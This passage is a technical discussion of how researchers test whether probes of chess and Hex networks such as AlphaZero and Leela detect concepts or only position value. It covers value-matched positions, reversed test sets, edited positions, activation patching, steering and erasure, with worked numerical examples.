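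The grids differ considerably between concepts. Scores for checks, queen captures and threats rise over the first blocks of the trained AlphaZero network. McGrath and colleagues explain that convolutions need several blocks to pass information along a bishop's full diagonal, so at first only captures by nearby pieces are predictable. Their decomposition of the activations into recurring patterns, which used no labels, supports this explanation. A pattern in the first block marks diagonal moves of up to three squares, and longer moves appear in later blocks. The score for mating threats keeps rising through the whole network.

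Some concepts hardly become predictable, such as the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as that player's bishop. Most of the low-scoring concepts involve pawns, and the team suspect that the sparsity penalty is the cause, since there are more pawns on the board than any other type of piece. The value confound would give a similar pattern, because in most positions details of pawn structure are only weakly related to who is winning.

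In Leela, the probes did well on pawn concepts mainly in the earlier blocks. Those scores probably don't come from value, since the value estimate should be least developed there. But two pawns of the same colour on one file also form a local pattern, which random convolutions may already expose, so the scores should be compared with those from an untrained network.

### Many concepts improve at once

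The strongest evidence for a shared cause is the timing. In AlphaZero, scores for many concepts begin to rise at around 32,000 training steps, when several other things also change.

| Training steps | What changes |
|---|---|
| 10,000 to 30,000 | The value output comes to depend on material |
| After 16,000 | The score for Stockfish's total evaluation starts to rise substantially |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The policy head adopts standard opening moves |
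| About 32,000 | Scores for many concepts start to rise, and king safety, threats and mobility start to affect value |
| 64,000 | The score for the total exceeds 0.75 from about block 10 |
| 100,000 | The training schedule cuts the learning rate to a tenth |
| 128,000 | The score for the total levels off |

A probe that reads only value would also improve at this stage. The network was getting stronger quickly. In games from ten tactical openings, the network at 64,000 steps beat the one at 32,000 steps by an estimated 365 Elo points, and the network at 128,000 steps beat the one at 64,000 by 152.

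But many other shared causes would produce the same curves. The network might learn king safety and mobility in the same period because both depend on which squares each piece attacks, which it has just learned to compute. Better play also produces better training games, which might make several concepts useful at once. McGrath and colleagues note that the timing depends on their training settings, such as how often the self-play program receives the newest network. The levelling-off at 128,000 steps may be partly due to the cut in the learning rate. Most of the times they report are successive doublings, from 16,000 to 128,000 steps, so two concepts reported to emerge at 32,000 steps may have emerged thousands of steps apart.

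Kramnik's assessment is a check that does not depend on probes. Before he saw the other results, he read samples of 100 games between successive versions of the network and described how they differed. In his view, the version at 16,000 training steps misjudged material in complex positions, the one at 32,000 had a solid grasp of it, and the one at 64,000 had improved mainly in king safety. This order is consistent with the regressions of value on Stockfish's sub-scores. His assessment shows that the network's play came to depend on the danger to the king. But a better value estimate could produce that change whether or not the network encodes king safety as a separate quantity, so the games cannot show whether the probes detect king safety or value.

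The order in which concepts emerge is more useful. Hammersborg and Strümke found that Leela came to strongly represent whether the player to move is in check before it represented threats to the two queens. If value were the only cause, a concept such as check would emerge only once the network could estimate value well. The policy head is a more natural explanation. A player in check has few legal moves, so a network that predicts moves has to detect check early. McGrath and colleagues report that AlphaZero starts to put most of its probability on legal moves while it is still learning from random games. On the 4×5 board, by contrast, the network represented check only weakly even though it learned to play optimally. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that this is because the ratio of legal to illegal moves is different on such a small board.

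This is only suggestive evidence about value, because scores for concepts that correlate weakly with value could also rise early because of the architecture. A more direct test would be to check when concepts with a value-only score near zero, such as whether the two sides contest an open file, become predictable. If their scores also rise at 32,000 steps, along with king safety, value cannot be the shared cause for them, and something more general is probably responsible for the other concepts too.

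### Some scores fall in later blocks

If a block is related to concepts only through value, a concept scores the qρ² derived earlier, where ρ is the concept's correlation with the network's final value estimate v and q is the share of v's variance that a linear probe can recover from that block. At a given checkpoint, q depends only on the block and ρ only on the concept. If the value confound holds in every block, the curves of score against depth for different concepts must therefore be proportional to each other.

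Suppose ρ² is 0.6 for one concept and 0.3 for another, and q is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 at blocks 3, 8 and 20. The first concept scores 0.12, 0.30 and 0.54, and the second scores 0.06, 0.15 and 0.27. The curves can differ in height, but they must rise and fall at the same blocks.

In AlphaZero's well-trained network, the score for the total evaluation stays high in the second half of the network, but the scores for Stockfish's middlegame material score, imbalance and threats peak early and then drop steeply. Since the score for q ought to be high near the value head, the early peaks must come at least partly from something in the activations other than q.

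The simple difference in piece counts becomes more predictable with depth, while Stockfish's material score becomes less predictable. Both should correlate with value to a similar degree, so value alone is unlikely to explain the opposite trends. Stockfish's score also includes terms for where the pieces stand, and the later blocks may have dropped or re-encoded that information.

The curves could fall even if the probes use only the network's estimate of the result, because the network may hold more than one such estimate. An early block might compute a crude estimate that mostly counts pieces, and later blocks might replace it with a better one that allows for recaptures and attacks. If the crude estimate correlates at 0.9 with Stockfish's material score and the final one at 0.6, a value-only probe's score falls from 0.81 to 0.36. This explanation is less convincing for threats, because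 a refined estimate should depend more on a threat to win a piece than a simple count does.

Probe scores might also fall with depth in a network with random weights. McGrath and colleagues describe the decline for imbalance in one passage as a drop after about 100,000 steps, and in another as a decline in later layers at all points in training. If scores already decline with depth in the earliest networks, the cause may be that each block mixes the piece locations a little more. Researchers would then need to compare the decline in the trained network with that in an untrained one before interpreting it.

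A linear probe's score can fall even when the network still holds the information. Pálsson and Björnsson demonstrated this with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Their autoencoder compressed the 768 numbers that describe a chess position to 32 and reconstructed them with 99.7% accuracy. As training went on, a linear probe on the narrow layer got worse at telling whether White had a queen, even though the reconstruction contained that information, which could only have come through the narrow layer. A small neural network used as a probe followed the trend correctly. McGrath and colleagues allow that AlphaZero's later blocks may either discard information about threats or encode it nonlinearly.

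An early peak is also evidence about the early block only. For example, if a threats probe scores 0.55 at its peak and 0.20 in the last block, and value alone predicts threats with an R² of 0.20, then value alone can't explain the peak but could explain all of the last block's score. Anyone claiming that the network represents threats should specify which blocks, and the value-only score should be plotted alongside the probe score at every block and checkpoint shown.

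## Testing on positions where concept and value disagree

The correlation between a concept and position value comes from the choice of positions, so a researcher can choose test positions where it is absent or reversed. For example, when a player is a rook ahead but about to be checkmated, a material probe should score that player as ahead and a value probe should score them as losing. Comparisons with an untrained network or another block leave the correlation in place, and regressing value out relies on a fitted curve.

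### Matching positions on value

To match positions, the researcher sorts them into narrow bands by the network's estimate v. In each band, the researcher discards positions at random until equal numbers with and without the concept remain, then fits a new probe to the rest. The invented counts below describe 5,000 positions where the player to move is ahead in material and 5,000 where the player is not.

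| Band of v (invented data) | Ahead in material | Not ahead | Kept from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 to −0.6 | 200 | 1,800 | 200 |
| −0.6 to −0.2 | 600 | 1,400 | 600 |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 1,400 | 600 | 600 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 1,800 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,600 |

Before matching, guessing the more common label in each band is right for 7,400 of the 10,000 positions, a guessing-corrected score of 0.48. After matching, both labels are equally common in every band, so this strategy scores 0. A probe fitted to the 5,200 matched positions should therefore score about 0 if the layer encodes only value, but its score should stay high if the layer encodes the material advantage itself.

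Five bands are too few, because positions with a material advantage still tend to have higher v within each band. If v is spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the share of positions with the advantage rises linearly with v, as in the table, a predictor given the exact v scores 0.14 on the matched positions. With 50 bands it scores 0.014.

Matching discards more positions when the confound is stronger. In each band, the value-only guess is wrong for the smaller group, and matching keeps that group plus an equal number from the larger one. On a balanced data set, the share of positions kept is therefore 1 minus the value-only score. That share is 52% here, where the score is 0.48, and would be 10% at a score of 0.9. The smallest training set in the AlphaZero study had 50,363 positions, so keeping 52% would leave about 26,000 for a probe with 16,384 weights.

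For rare concepts, the researcher can avoid most of this loss by matching before balancing. If one position in fifty has a property, 49 lack it for each one that has it. Even in a band where most positions in a balanced set have the property, the unbalanced data therefore usually contains enough positions without it. With the proportions in the table, all 5,000 positions with the property would be matched.

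Matching a continuous concept such as material difference means keeping the same mix of values in every band. Players who are nine points ahead are almost never losing badly, so the researcher may have to narrow the concept's range, for example to three points either way. Snoek and colleagues found that discarding samples can raise a decoder's accuracy, and this applies here too. A simple check is to compare the original probe's errors on the kept and discarded positions.

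Like regression, matching can give a layer a positive score for a concept it doesn't encode. In the earlier example, where value is the sum of material and king safety, a layer that encodes only material scores 0 for king safety in ordinary positions. In matched positions it scores 0.33, if matching leaves the spread of each concept label and of v unchanged.

### Testing where the correlation is reversed

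A researcher can instead train the probe on ordinary positions and test it on positions where the correlation has the opposite sign. For material, the test set could combine positions where the player to move is at least three points ahead but v is below −0.3 with positions where the player is three points behind but v is above 0.3.

Testing requires far fewer positions than training. If 2% of 30,000 test positions qualify, there are 600, and the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 2 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a probe that tracks material from one that tracks value, because the probe that tracks value would be wrong about which side is ahead in material in nearly all of these positions.

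The next table gives the R² that different layers would produce. The concept and v each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.7 in ordinary positions, 0 in matched ones and −0.7 in reversed ones. The noisy copy is the concept plus independent noise of variance 1.

| What the layer holds | Ordinary training and testing | Matched training and testing | Ordinary training, reversed testing |
|---|---|---|---|
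| v only | 0.49 | 0 | −1.47 |
| The concept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A noisy copy of the concept | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A noisy copy of the concept, and v | 0.66 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

A negative R² means that the predictions are worse than always predicting the average. In the last row, the layer contains the concept, but the ordinary probe fails on reversed positions because it also relies on v. Failure on reversed positions shows that the probe depended on value, and only a probe refitted to matched positions can show whether the layer holds anything beyond value. Success is strong evidence that it does, because value would push the predictions the wrong way. The test also avoids the false score for king safety, because material and king safety are unrelated in that example's ordinary positions, so the probe learns no weight on material.

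The researcher should select positions using the network's v, not a deep engine search. A search may find a forced mate against the player who is ahead in material while v is still high for that player. A probe that reads v would then get the material right, so the position can't distinguish it from a probe that reads material. Early blocks are harder to test because they may hold a cruder value estimate that agrees with material even where the final v does not.

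A probe may fail on unusual positions because the network processes them badly in general. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to copy Stockfish's moves. On ordinary test positions, all its moves were legal and 56% matched Stockfish's first choice. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were still legal but only 2% matched.

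Positions where the player with more material is losing occur in real games, but they are often sharp, with exposed kings and undefended pieces. A second test set can show how much this sharpness affects the probe. Its positions should have as many possible captures and attackers near the kings as the first set, but material and value should agree. If the probe fails on both sets, sharpness may be the cause. If it fails only where material and value disagree, it probably relies on value.

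### Paired and edited positions

Pairs of closely related positions allow a more direct comparison. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tests chess engines on rules that any sound evaluation should obey. For example, the evaluation should not change when a player makes the only legal move or the strongest one. Suppose White is a queen down in the middle of an exchange and can recapture to reach an equal position. The material difference is −9 before the recapture and 0 after it, while position value is 0 both times. A material probe's prediction should therefore rise by about 9, while a value probe's should not change. A real network's evaluation can change after such a move, so researchers should keep only pairs where v stays nearly constant.

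Other pairs change the value but keep the concept the same. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) uses "nearby negatives", which keep the early moves of a good continuation but replace a later move with a weaker one that loses the advantage. These help expose patterns, such as "Black has a pawn on d6", that can separate good positions from bad ones without explaining the advantage. If both positions in such a pair have the same material, a material probe should give the same prediction for both.

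A researcher can also edit a position by hand. Moving White's pawn from g2 to g4 weakens the shelter of a king on g1, so the handcrafted king-safety score falls. But v probably falls too, so the output of a probe that tracks value would change as well. The researcher therefore needs a second edit for comparison that lowers v by the same amount without affecting either king, such as doubling two pawns on the other side of the board.

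Suppose two edits to a position each lower its value v by 0.08, but only the first changes the king-safety score, lowering it by 0.5 pawns. If a value-only probe predicts one pawn of king safety per unit of v, its prediction falls by 0.08 pawns after either edit. The prediction of a probe that reads king safety falls by 0.5 pawns after the first edit and stays the same after the second.

A researcher can generate many edits and select the useful ones instead of designing each edit. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* generates many small random changes, each affecting one square or piece, and looks for those that matter to a player who calculates ahead but have little effect on shallow heuristics. For a probe, the useful edits change the concept but barely change v. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* instead requires the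 edited position to be legal and slightly worse in value. That suits a study of move choice, but it means every pair differs in value.

In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026), researchers shifted one king or pawn in 25 chess puzzles, and a language model's chosen move changed in 96% of the variants. Editing a position can also create an inconsistent input. AlphaZero receives the last eight positions, so shifting a pawn only in the newest one makes it appear to have jumped. The researcher should make the same change throughout the history, or replace earlier moves so that the game leads to the edited position.

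Often an edit to a position cannot change one concept alone. McGrath and colleagues give the example of an absolutely pinned queen, which cannot leave the line of the pin without exposing its own king to check. Suppose White has a rook on e1, and Black has a queen on e7 in front of a king on e8. The concept "White can capture the queen" is true here. Moving the queen to another file makes it false but also puts Black's king in check, and if it is White's turn, the edited position is illegal.

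A white pawn on e2 would block the file and avoid the check, so the two labels are easier to separate than the example implies. But the pawn also changes the pawn structure and the rook's mobility, and White no longer wins a queen for a rook, so v falls sharply. To keep v constant, the researcher would have to give White compensation elsewhere, which changes another concept. For this concept, it is easier to look for positions where taking the queen starts an even trade, because there the label is true and v can still be near 0.

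### AlphaZero's largest probe errors

An existing probe's errors may also show where concept and value disagree. McGrath and colleagues took the probe for the Stockfish 8 total score at block 10 after a million training steps, where it was most accurate. They squared its error on each of the 30,000 test positions and examined the roughly 15 with errors above the 99.95th percentile. This was the first combination of concept, block and checkpoint they tried, and they did not tune the cutoff.

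In all 12 outliers mentioned earlier, where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. The preprint adds that White could often do so without an exchange, while the journal version describes the capture as part of an exchange sequence. Few positions in human games have a capturable queen, so this pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance.

McGrath and colleagues attribute the errors to differences in search. Stockfish searches deeper during exchanges, so its evaluation formula can ignore a pending capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the recapture. A probe that reproduced Stockfish's formula would also ignore the capture. This one did not, which suggests that it read AlphaZero's own evaluation. A probe for Stockfish's total score can be expected to read value, but probes for material or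 king safety could be using the same estimate.

Alternatively, the probe may have combined a count of the pieces with a signal for whether a player can capture the queen, which probes can also predict from AlphaZero's activations. The outliers lie close together in a two-dimensional plot of the block's activations, which fits either explanation. The 15 extreme errors are also weak evidence about the other 29,985 positions, where McGrath and colleagues think many errors are simply failures of the probe.

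A test on all 30,000 positions would be more informative. Among positions with the same Stockfish total, a probe's predictions should rise with v if it reads AlphaZero's evaluation and be unrelated to v if it reads the total. Positions halfway through an exchange, which occur in most games, would make a good test set for a material probe.

### Generated boards in Hex

Researchers can also build positions from scratch, as Lovering and colleagues did for the board game Hex in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain. There are no captures or draws. They probed an AlphaZero-style network with eight layers of 512 units, built for a 9×9 board, at 21 stages of training.

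Their nine concepts are patterns of pieces. In a bridge, for instance, two pieces share two empty neighbouring cells, so if the opponent fills one, the owner can connect the pieces by filling the other. Seven concepts favour the player who owns the pattern. The other two mark cells that neither player has any reason to fill, such as dead cells, which cannot affect the outcome.

The team generated 2,500 boards per concept and used about 2,000 for training and 500 for testing. To make a board with the concept, they placed the pattern on an empty board and added random enemy pieces. For a board without it, they kept the same statistics but scattered the pattern's own pieces. These boards were the "long-term" version of each concept. For the "short-term" version, they connected the pattern to the edges of the board, so using it was enough to win.

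As a control, researchers probing a network on Hex boards shuffled the cells' contents in the same random way on every board, then fitted new probes to the network's activations on the scrambled boards. These boards contain the same information but make no sense as Hex positions. The reported score, selectivity, is a probe's accuracy on the real boards minus its accuracy on the scrambled ones.

Selectivity was high for short-term concepts, slightly lower for long-term ones, and lowest for the two patterns of useless cells. Probes for short-term concepts did best in the final layers, and probes for long-term concepts did best in the middle layers. The same was true in networks with two and four layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term concepts may need information from the whole board, and therefore more layers, or may feed directly into the choice of move.

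The team also tested whether the program uses the concepts in play, building 100 boards for each concept. On the boards for the seven helpful patterns, the program had to answer a threat with the pattern's move or lose. By the end of training, it used all seven patterns to win. In a quarter of the tests for concepts about useless cells, however, it still wasted moves on those cells. Performance on these tests began to improve before probe accuracy did, and the team take this as a sign that the search discovers concepts before the network encodes them.

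The matched negatives rule out piece counts as an explanation, because both kinds of board have the same number of pieces, but they don't control for value. Scattering the pieces of a bridge breaks a connection, so on average the owner's prospects get worse. In the short-term version, the owner of an intact pattern has a winning chain, while scattered pieces usually don't form one. A probe that detects only who is winning could therefore separate the two groups very well.

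The scrambled boards don't help either. The network's value estimate for a scrambled board carries almost no information about who was winning on the original, so a probe that uses only value falls to about chance there and keeps nearly all its selectivity.

Value would also explain why short-term concepts were easiest to decode in the final layers, next to the value head. The long-term results are better evidence that the network represents the concepts themselves, because those scores peaked in the middle layers, while a probe that detected only value should improve with depth.

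The team notes that it never used the network's value output, so a value-only score would have taken only one more fit per concept. Matching can also be cleaner in Hex because the program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. A researcher could use it to determine the true winner of every board and compare only boards where the pattern's owner wins. Hex has no draws, so matching on the true result takes only two bands, though the network's own estimate could still vary within each.

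The tests of play do not settle whether the network represents a concept either, because a program that evaluates positions accurately can find the only winning move by search even if its network does not represent a bridge. Lovering and colleagues call success on these tests necessary but insufficient, and concede that every test could be read as stopping an opponent who is about to win. They also acknowledge that they ran no counterfactual study, so they have not shown that failing to recognise a concept on a board leads to failing to use it there.

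### Shuffled starting positions

Changing the data can lower a probe's accuracy without testing whether the probe relies on position value. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* compares standard chess with Chess960 on six strategic themes. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back rank so that players cannot rely on memorised openings. The standard positions come from a published collection of 1,500 test positions. For Chess960, players rated above 2200 labelled 240 positions from high-level games, 40 per theme.

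The researchers fitted three kinds of probe to four of the 18 layers of a chess transformer. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the logistic regression probe. Guessing would score 50.

| Theme | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn | 77.0 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn | 77.2 | 70.4 | 62.9 |
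| Centre control | 70.6 | 69.2 | 65.9 |
| Knight outposts | 79.6 | 67.9 | 58.9 |
| Open files and diagonals | 72.9 | 63.3 | 61.4 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 81.8 | 72.6 | 70.4 |

Accuracy was between 1 and 12 percentage points lower on Chess960 than on standard chess for all six themes and all three kinds of probe. That is less than the "10-20%" drop stated in the paper's abstract. With 40 Chess960 positions per theme, sampling error could account for several points of any single drop, though probably not for a drop in all 18 comparisons. The researchers interpret the drop as reliance on memorised patterns instead of understanding.

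This probe was even less accurate when trained on Chess960 alone. The authors suggest that Chess960 positions are inherently harder for the model, but the probe also had fewer than 240 training positions for 1,024 weights.

The study doesn't control for value, and shuffling the starting position doesn't add that control. A knight outpost helps its owner in both standard chess and Chess960, so outposts probably correlate with value in the same direction in both. A probe that detects only value could therefore transfer well, so good transfer would not have ruled out the confound. The drop in performance doesn't establish the confound either, because the probes may have relied on structures from familiar openings, the two sets of experts may have applied the labels differently, or the network may evaluate Chess960 positions less accurately.

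Mészáros and colleagues found some support for the last possibility. From Chess960 starting positions, 96% of their similar network's moves were legal, but only 23% matched Stockfish's first choice, compared with 56% in ordinary test positions. The gap is partly due to starting positions offering many good moves. The network's move was among Stockfish's ten best 89% of the time, close to the 94% for ordinary positions.

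Probe accuracy by layer is more informative about value. It was 70–85% in layers 2 to 5 and had typically dropped to 50–65% by layer 15. The model scores moves, so its late layers probably carry an estimate of how good the position is. If that estimate predicted the themes well, the probes at layer 15 should have done well too. Value alone is therefore unlikely to explain the higher accuracy in the early layers. That accuracy may come from piece locations, since pawn advances and open files are visible on the board, but the study does not report a probe on the raw input to confirm this.

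## Changing the network's activations

A probe that passes every test on value-matched positions still shows only that a layer carries information about a concept. To find out whether the network uses that information, a researcher has to change the activations and see how the output changes. The researcher can replace the activations with those from another position (patching), add a fixed vector to them (steering) or remove the concept from them (erasure).

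If editing activations changes the network's output, the concept may not be the reason. An edit meant to change the network's representation of king safety, for example, may also change its estimate of position value. A causal test therefore needs to control for value, just as a probe does.

### Patching

In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on a "clean" position and a slightly different "corrupted" version, and stores the activations from the corrupted run. The researcher then reruns the clean position, replacing some activations in one layer with the stored ones and letting the later layers compute as usual. If the output changes, the replaced activations held information that differs between the positions and that later layers use.

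*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* applied this to Leela on the puzzles from its look-ahead probe, overwriting the activations of one square in one layer at a time. The team made the corrupted positions with the small random edits described earlier, keeping only edits that cut the correct move's probability below 10% in Leela but barely affected it in a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. They measured a patch's effect as the fall in the log-odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

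In the early layers, patching the altered square had the largest effect, since the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers, the square where the correct move lands mattered most, because the policy head scores a move from its start and end squares. In the middle layers, patching the square where the player's second move would land had a large effect. At layer 10, it lowered the correct move's log-odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the remaining squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

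The corrupted positions also differ from the clean ones in value. The team discarded corruptions that raised Leela's win probability minus its loss probability by more than 0.1, but set no limit on how much a corruption could lower it. This is a minor problem for the look-ahead claim. The network could store a general estimate of who is winning on any square, and it would be odd if that were mainly the square that a piece reaches two moves later.

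For a concept such as king safety, the difference in value is more serious. If the corrupted position has a weakened pawn shelter, the patch transfers both the weaker king and the lower evaluation. The researcher can avoid some of this by using edited positions with matching v, as described earlier, or by patching only the part of the activations that lies along the concept direction. With w as a unit vector in that direction, the patched activations are

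h′ = h_clean + (w·h_corrupted − w·h_clean) w

This leaves every direction at right angles to w unchanged. It still moves value if w itself points partly along the value direction.

Some look-ahead experiments tested more specific predictions. Each of Leela's 360 attention heads passes information between squares according to a 64 × 64 table of weights. In one head of layer 12, the team set to zero only the weight that carries information from the landing square of the player's second move to the landing square of the first. In over a tenth of the puzzles, the correct move's log-odds then fell by more than 1.5, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 weights together.

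The team also found 78 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the player's second move was a knight move, they blocked the knight heads from reading the square where the knight landed. They did the same for bishops and rooks. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, but blocking heads for the wrong piece had little effect. An estimate of who is winning gives no reason to expect that difference.

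A small effect is harder to interpret because another component may do the same job. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the single-weight test on puzzles that Leela gets wrong at the last layer but right at the one before. Among the puzzles where look-ahead was active, zeroing the weight removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of cases, while zeroing the other 4,095 weights together did so in 9.8%. When they zeroed both the original weight and the matching weight in a head of layer 13, the rate rose from 29.9% to 44.4%. The head in layer 13 partly backs up the one in layer 12, so testing either alone understates how much the network relies on the information.

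### Steering a chess language model

Steering changes the activations h of a layer to

h′ = h + αd

where d is a direction and α sets the size of the step. The direction can come from a probe's weights, or from the difference between the average activations of two groups of positions. In either case the researcher leaves the input alone and checks whether the network behaves as if the concept had changed.

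Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, did this with two small language models of 8 and 16 layers. He trained them only to predict the next character in 16 million human games written as text. The models never receive a board, so any information about where the pieces are must come from the list of moves. Linear probes on the larger model correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares.

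Karvonen then tried to delete pieces from the model's internal board. He found a piece that the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's "my pawn" vector for c2 from the activations in several layers. He left the game text unchanged. He sampled five moves in each of 5,000 cases and counted how many were legal on a board without that piece.

| Moves of the 16-layer model | Legal on the original board | Legal with the piece removed |
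|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| After the edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The unedited model often moved the piece that the new board lacks, which explains the 40.5%. Discouraging moves with that piece cannot fully explain the rise to 92.0%, because the left column shows that at least 6.6% of the edited model's moves were legal only if the piece was gone (92.0 minus 85.4). These moves, such as moving another piece to its square, show that the model was treating the square as empty.

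This is strong evidence that the direction stands for the piece and not for value. Deleting a pawn also makes the position worse, but a lower evaluation does not make c2 available to the queen. The edit also made the model's representation of other pawns less distinct. In the 8-layer model, editing one layer at a time gave between 7.7% and 85.5% legal moves depending on the layer, with the best result in the middle of the network.

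Karvonen's other experiment concerned the players' strength. Probes could tell whether a player's rating was below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for probes on a model with random weights. To steer the model, he averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, subtracted the weak average from the strong, and added the resulting skill vector to the model at every character. The table shows how often the 16-layer model then beat the weakest level of Stockfish 16, counting a draw as half a win.

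| Start of the game | No steering | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen suggests that the model treats a game with random moves as one between weak players and continues it accordingly. His probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill, which supports this. The improvement in play from adding the vector is better evidence than the decline from subtracting it, because many changes to the activations make play worse and few make it better.

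What the vector represents is less clear than with the deleted pawn. Games between strong players also have fewer blunders, different openings and perhaps more balanced positions, so the difference between the averages may include these differences too. The network's better play doesn't settle the question, because it could result from a vector that represents either "the players are strong" or "the position is normal". Matching the two groups of games on position value and opening before averaging would narrow down the possibilities.

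### When a step along the concept also moves value

If the concept direction and the value direction have a cosine of 0.8, a step of length 1 along the concept direction also moves the activations 0.8 along the value direction. So if a researcher steers along the "king safety" direction and the network's moves improve, the improvement may come from the movement along the value direction.

A cosine of this size can arise in two very different ways. In the first, the probe mixes king safety with value. One unit in a late layer might hold v and another a noisy king-safety signal, as in the earlier example where the best probe gave the noisy signal a weight of 0.34 and value a weight of 0.46. Rescaled to length 1, these weights are about 0.6 and 0.8, so the probe's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with value.

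An early layer might have one unit for king safety K and one for material M, with no estimate of value yet. Later layers compute the value v = 0.8K + 0.6M. The concept direction is the king-safety unit. The direction that raises v fastest is (0.8, 0.6), and its cosine with the king-safety unit is again 0.8. This time the probe's direction captures only king safety, and the two directions overlap because the network uses king safety to evaluate the position.

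The table shows what three steps do in each layer, if the late layer's value unit feeds straight into the value head.

| Step | Late layer: king signal | Late layer: value | Early layer: king safety | Early layer: material | Early layer: value at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 along the concept direction | +0.6 | +0.8 | +1 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 0.8 along the value direction | 0 | +0.8 | +0.64 | +0.48 | +0.8 |
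| Concept direction with its value part removed | +0.6 | 0 | +0.36 | −0.48 | 0 |

A step along the concept direction raises the output value v by 0.8 in both layers. The increase is contamination from position value in the late layer but is expected in the early layer, because a network that evaluates positions partly by king safety has to raise its evaluation when the king becomes safer. A change in v after an early intervention is therefore not evidence of a value confound. If v did not change, the researcher would have reason to doubt that the network uses the concept to evaluate positions, though it might still use it to choose moves.

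The most important control is a step along the value direction, sized to change the network's output v by as much as the concept step does. This is why the table uses a value step of 0.8 and not 1. If both steps have the same effect on the moves, the experiment provides no evidence about the concept.

Another control removes the value part from the concept direction. Subtracting 0.8 times the value direction leaves a vector of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. In the late layer, this vector contains only the king signal. Adding it raises the probe's reading by 0.36 instead of 1, so its effect should be weaker. Multiplying the vector by 2.8 would restore the full reading, but the step would then be 1.7 long, and large steps cause other problems.

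In the early layer, removing the value part does harm because the remaining vector lowers material by 0.48 while raising king safety by 0.36, the same trade-off that appears among positions of equal value. A researcher who used this vector might conclude that "king safety" makes the network play as if it had lost a pawn. Comparing probe readings for other concepts, such as material and mobility, before and after the step would reveal the side effect.

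For an early layer, it is better to keep the full concept direction and block its effect through value at a later layer. The researcher steers at, say, layer 4 and lets the network run to a later layer where v is readable. The researcher then resets the activations' component along the value direction to what it was without steering, and lets the remaining layers run. Any remaining change in the moves does not depend on the value reading at that layer. Steering could still act through value, however, because a second copy of the value estimate may exist along another direction.

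Random directions are the most common control and the weakest against the value confound. Steps along them test whether any disturbance of the same size has the same effect. In a layer with 768 activations per square, however, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the value direction, compared with 0.8 in the example. Random steps therefore barely change value, and a direction that works only through value will have a much larger effect.

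A stricter comparison is to steer along the direction of a probe fitted to labels shuffled within value groups, the control described earlier. That direction reflects little besides the concept's relationship with value, so the result shows how much of the original effect could be due to value.

The remaining control is to test a prediction that follows from the concept but not from value. If a researcher steers a layer to signal that the player's king is in danger, the network should give more probability to moves that shelter or defend that king, compared with other moves that an engine rates as equally good. A lower value estimate alone would not explain this shift. Karvonen's intervention to delete a pawn passed this kind of test, but there was no such test for his skill vector.

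*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* deals with a similar rival explanation, the network's confidence. This 2026 study used Maia-3, a chess transformer that imitates human players and takes a rating as input. Its author removed the output of each of the 128 attention heads in turn, measured how much the score of a given move changed, and calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered. For knight forks, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers as the rating input rose from 700 to 2500.

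A stronger player is also more certain of a good move, so the shift might only track confidence. To test this, the author measured the best alternative to the fork, whose probability falls from about 0.14 to between 0.06 and 0.09 as the rating rises. The heads that mattered for this alternative still moved 0.22 to 0.29 layers deeper, depending on the forking piece. Confidence cannot explain this result, which does show that part of the shift is common to all moves. Comparing each knight fork with the best other move in the same position leaves a shift of about 0.51 layers that is specific to the fork. An experiment on king safety could subtract the effect of an equal step in value in the same way.

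### Erasing as a test of use

In an erasure test, often called amnesic probing, researchers remove the concept from a layer's activations, let the rest of the network run, and look for a change in the moves or the evaluation. The removal methods are the same ones described earlier for regressing out value. If performance drops, researchers usually conclude that the network was using the concept.

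Take the late layer again, with its king signal n and value v. A simple erasure deletes the component along the probe's direction, (0.6, 0.8). The two units then hold

king unit: 0.64n − 0.48v

value unit: 0.36v − 0.48n

The edit removes 64% of the value signal from the value unit but only 36% of the king signal from the king unit. The king signal has also leaked into the unit that feeds the value head. The evaluation will get much worse, even if the network never used the king signal.

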